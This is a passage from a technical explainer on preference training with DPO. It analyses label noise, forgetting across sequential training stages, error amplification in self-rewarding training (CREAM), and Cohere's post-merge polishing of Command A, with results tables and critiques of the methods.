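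Correcting the loss worked nearly as well. With 10% of labels flipped, rDPO reached a win rate of 65.9%, which is 6.2 of the 8.7 points that the learned merge gained over plain iterative DPO. A merge with equal weights reached only 63.7%. The learned merge's 2.5-point lead over rDPO is uncertain because it comes from the merge's best setting, and the merge's win rate ranged from 63.0% to 68.4% depending on the strength of the term that favours even weights. Fu and Xue didn't test the two methods together, but a developer could combine them, since the merge changes the reference model and rDPO changes the loss.

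### Training on two datasets in sequence

A developer who obtains a second preference dataset after training on the first may continue training the existing model instead of starting again. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model retains the first objective after training on a second. They used DPO to train LoRA adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From each of four datasets they took two objectives and trained on one after the other, in both orders. The second stage used the first stage's model as its reference.

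The score is the share of held-out pairs on which training widened the gap in favour of the preferred answer, compared with the original model. A score of 50% means no overall change.

| Dataset | First objective, then second | First, after stage 1 | First, after stage 2 | Second, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 59.7% |
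| HelpSteer2 | Verbose, then coherent | 86.1% | 80.1% | 59.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent, then verbose | 66.0% | 57.0% | 83.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 87.9% |

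Much of the difference comes from whether the objectives conflict. On HH-RLHF, training for harmlessness alone lowered the helpfulness score to 38%, and training for helpfulness alone lowered the harmlessness score to 41%. In both orders, the second stage undid part of the first stage's gain. On UltraFeedback, training for either objective alone raised the other's score to about 85%, and the second stage raised both scores a little further.

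The strength of the preference signal also mattered. Many harmlessness examples in PKU-SafeRLHF pair a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer. A model learns that distinction easily, and later training on helpfulness did not weaken it.

Training order had a large effect on how much the model forgot, but less on its final scores. On HH-RLHF, helpfulness lost 10.7 points when it was trained first, while harmlessness lost 5.6 when it was first. Yet no final score in any of the four datasets differed by more than 4 points between the two orders. On HH-RLHF, training for harmlessness first gave final scores about 2 points higher on both objectives, but with one run for each order and at most 1,000 test pairs, that difference could be due to chance. Developers also can't expect to fix a weak objective by training on it last, since coherence and PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness ended below 60% in either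 order.

Bhandari and colleagues didn't train a model on both datasets together, so their results don't show whether mixing would have preserved more. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, the best merge did better than training in sequence.

Averages can also hide losses in staged training. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average reward gap on the helpfulness pairs rose from 0.62 to 1.23, but the share of pairs that had improved fell by 10 percentage points. Large gains on some pairs evidently outweighed losses on many others.

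### How forgetting differs from label noise

A model trained in stages can forget what it learned earlier even when no labels are wrong. Bhandari and colleagues found no pair with opposite labels in the two halves of HH-RLHF, and fewer than 1% of the prompts appeared in both. The model still lost some of what it had learned, so a loss between stages is not by itself evidence that noise has accumulated.

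Forgetting can even limit how much errors accumulate. After the second stage on HH-RLHF, the model kept 31% of the average reward gap it had learned for helpfulness when trained on helpfulness first, and 76% of the gap for harmlessness when trained on harmlessness first. If errors fade at the same rate as correct preferences, these shares are rough values of c. An error from the first dataset would then shrink in the second stage unless the new labels repeated it.

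To check whether noisy labels in a later stage made the model worse at an earlier objective, a developer can test the model after each stage on trusted preference pairs for that objective, then repeat the later stage with corrected labels. If the score on those pairs falls by the same amount, the cause is forgetting or a conflict between the objectives. Adding some of the earlier pairs to the new data may reduce forgetting, but a loss that corrects for flipped labels would not.

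Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the second objective directly opposes the first by comparing the gradients of the two objectives during the second stage. The gradients were nearly perpendicular in every run, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. They take this as evidence that indirect drift, not direct opposition, causes the forgetting. But the cosines were just as close to zero on UltraFeedback, where the objectives clearly helped each other. With 84 million trainable weights, most pairs of directions are close to perpendicular anyway, so the measure doesn't seem able to distinguish help from harm.

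### When a model labels its own answers

Self-rewarding training can pass on errors through the labels as well as the answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, ranks them itself, and trains with DPO on the best and the worst. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *CREAM* with a Llama-3 and a Llama-2 model of about 7 billion parameters each. They first fine-tuned the models on 3,400 human-annotated examples. In each round, the model wrote five answers per prompt and ranked them by implicit reward, which compares its probability for each answer with the initial model's.

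This method can enlarge an error. Suppose the implicit reward favours the worse of two answers by 0.1, a preference of about 52%. The label records only which answer scored higher, so training treats the slight preference as certain and widens the gap. This corresponds to c above 1 in the recursion. Wang and colleagues prove that alternating between labelling and training converges, because neither step can raise the loss. But the loss measures how well the model agrees with its own labels, so the process can converge on wrong labels.

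The table gives average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and maths. The external labels came from a separate reward model, which also had access to the correct answers to the training questions for these tests.

| Model and labels | Before DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, own labels | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
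| Llama-3, own labels with CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3, external labels | 80.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 | – | – | – |
| Llama-2, own labels | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 | – | – | – |
| Llama-2, own labels with CREAM | 49.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 | – | – | – |
| Llama-2, external labels | 49.4 | 58.9 | 59.4 | – | – | – |

Llama-3 trained on its own labels improved for one round and then lost 0.3, 1.4, 3.8 and 7.0 points in the next four. A c above 1 would produce losses that grow each round like this. The later rounds also had to reuse prompts, because each round used about 9,600 pairs and there were only 21,000 prompts in all. But reuse alone can't explain the decline, because CREAM went through as many rounds and stayed within a point of its peak.

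The labels seem to be the main problem. Llama-2 also trained on its own answers when the labels were external, but it gained 10 points instead of losing 9. Part of that difference must come from the correct answers, which added information that self-labelling lacks.

CREAM, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, uses disagreement between successive models as a warning. The current model and its predecessor each rank the five answers, which form ten possible pairs. The consistency rate C is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The loss for a best-and-worst pair is then

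C·L(w, l) + (1 − C)·L(l, w).

This is the cDPO loss with ε = 1 − C, so the disagreement between the two models replaces an audited noise rate.

However, two successive models can agree and both be wrong. C was 0.92 between the first and second rounds. If the models' errors were independent, 92% agreement would mean each model was wrong about 4% of the time, but Wang and colleagues found that the models ranked at most about 70% of test pairs correctly. The models evidently shared most of their mistakes, and the method assumed a noise rate of 8% when the actual rate was probably closer to 30%.

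The first round raises another doubt about how CREAM works. Wang and colleagues report an average C of 0.39 for that round, but also 0.73 for what seems to be the same comparison. When C is below one half, the loss is lowest when the model slightly prefers the answer it had ranked worst. If they used 0.39 in training, accuracy rose in that round even though the loss favoured the reversed labels.

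Other remedies helped less than CREAM. Averaging the rewards of three models trained with different learning rates gave Llama-3 an accuracy of 81.3% after two rounds, compared with 80.7% for a single model and 83.4% for CREAM. Reducing the weight of the ordinary DPO loss to a quarter also gave 81.3%, so smaller updates alone don't account for CREAM's result. Measuring consistency against the external reward model instead of the model's predecessor raised Llama-2's accuracy after one round from 48.8% to 50.2%, but made almost no difference for Llama-3.

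These tests used small models and questions with checkable answers. A stronger model should make fewer labelling errors, which lowers e. It may not lower c, because even an accurate model can reinforce the few biases it has.

### Preference training after a merge

Developers can also use a later stage to repair a merge. Cohere did this with Command A, a 111-billion-parameter language model it released in 2025. Separate teams started from the same instruction-following model and trained expert models for areas such as code, maths, safety and languages. Cohere merged these by weighted averaging, trained new experts from the merged model on preference data, and merged again.

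The merged model then went through a phase that Cohere calls polishing, meant to fix faults from merging and bring the model's tone and style closer to what people prefer. It had three steps:

1. Generate four answers to each prompt, choose the best with a reward model, and train the model to imitate it.
2. Train on preference pairs made from the answers with the highest and lowest reward scores. For maths and code, prefer answers that are correct or pass all the tests. Drop pairs whose labels contradict the reward model.
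3. Train with reinforcement learning on new answers. Cohere alternated between this and training on fixed pairs, and found that doing so helped to avoid regressions and limit exploitation of the reward model.

Cohere reports that polishing did more than any other step to make Command A's answers both safe and helpful. Polishing after merging also fits the finding by Aakanksha and colleagues that merging before DPO gave the larger safety gain. But Command A wasn't a controlled experiment, and polishing added new data and training besides repairing any damage from the merge. Its success therefore doesn't show how much damage there was, or whether label noise caused any of it.

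Cohere also found that merging several runs that differed only in their random seed slightly improved the multilingual expert after supervised fine-tuning, but not after preference training. The merge should have helped in both cases if chance differences between runs had been a major source of error in the preference-trained models. In maths, Cohere found strict correctness checks unnecessary for supervised fine-tuning but critical for preference training, where a wrong solution can reverse a label.

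Cohere also found that experts could interfere with each other because of small differences in style or format in their shared data. To find such cases, it tested merges that left out one expert at a time. To prevent them, it added a little data from other areas to each expert's training. An unexplained drop in performance after a merge may therefore come from formatting, which relabelling would not fix.

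In polishing, reward-model scores helped choose the answers to imitate, label the pairs and filter them. Random scoring errors can partly cancel over many steps, but a consistent bias enters at each one, and the filter removes some of the labels that would correct it. Checks such as unit tests limit this bias for code, but no such test exists for tone or style. A developer following a similar recipe could hold out a set of human-labelled pairs from every stage and test the model on them after each one, because a bias in the reward model won't show up in its own scores.
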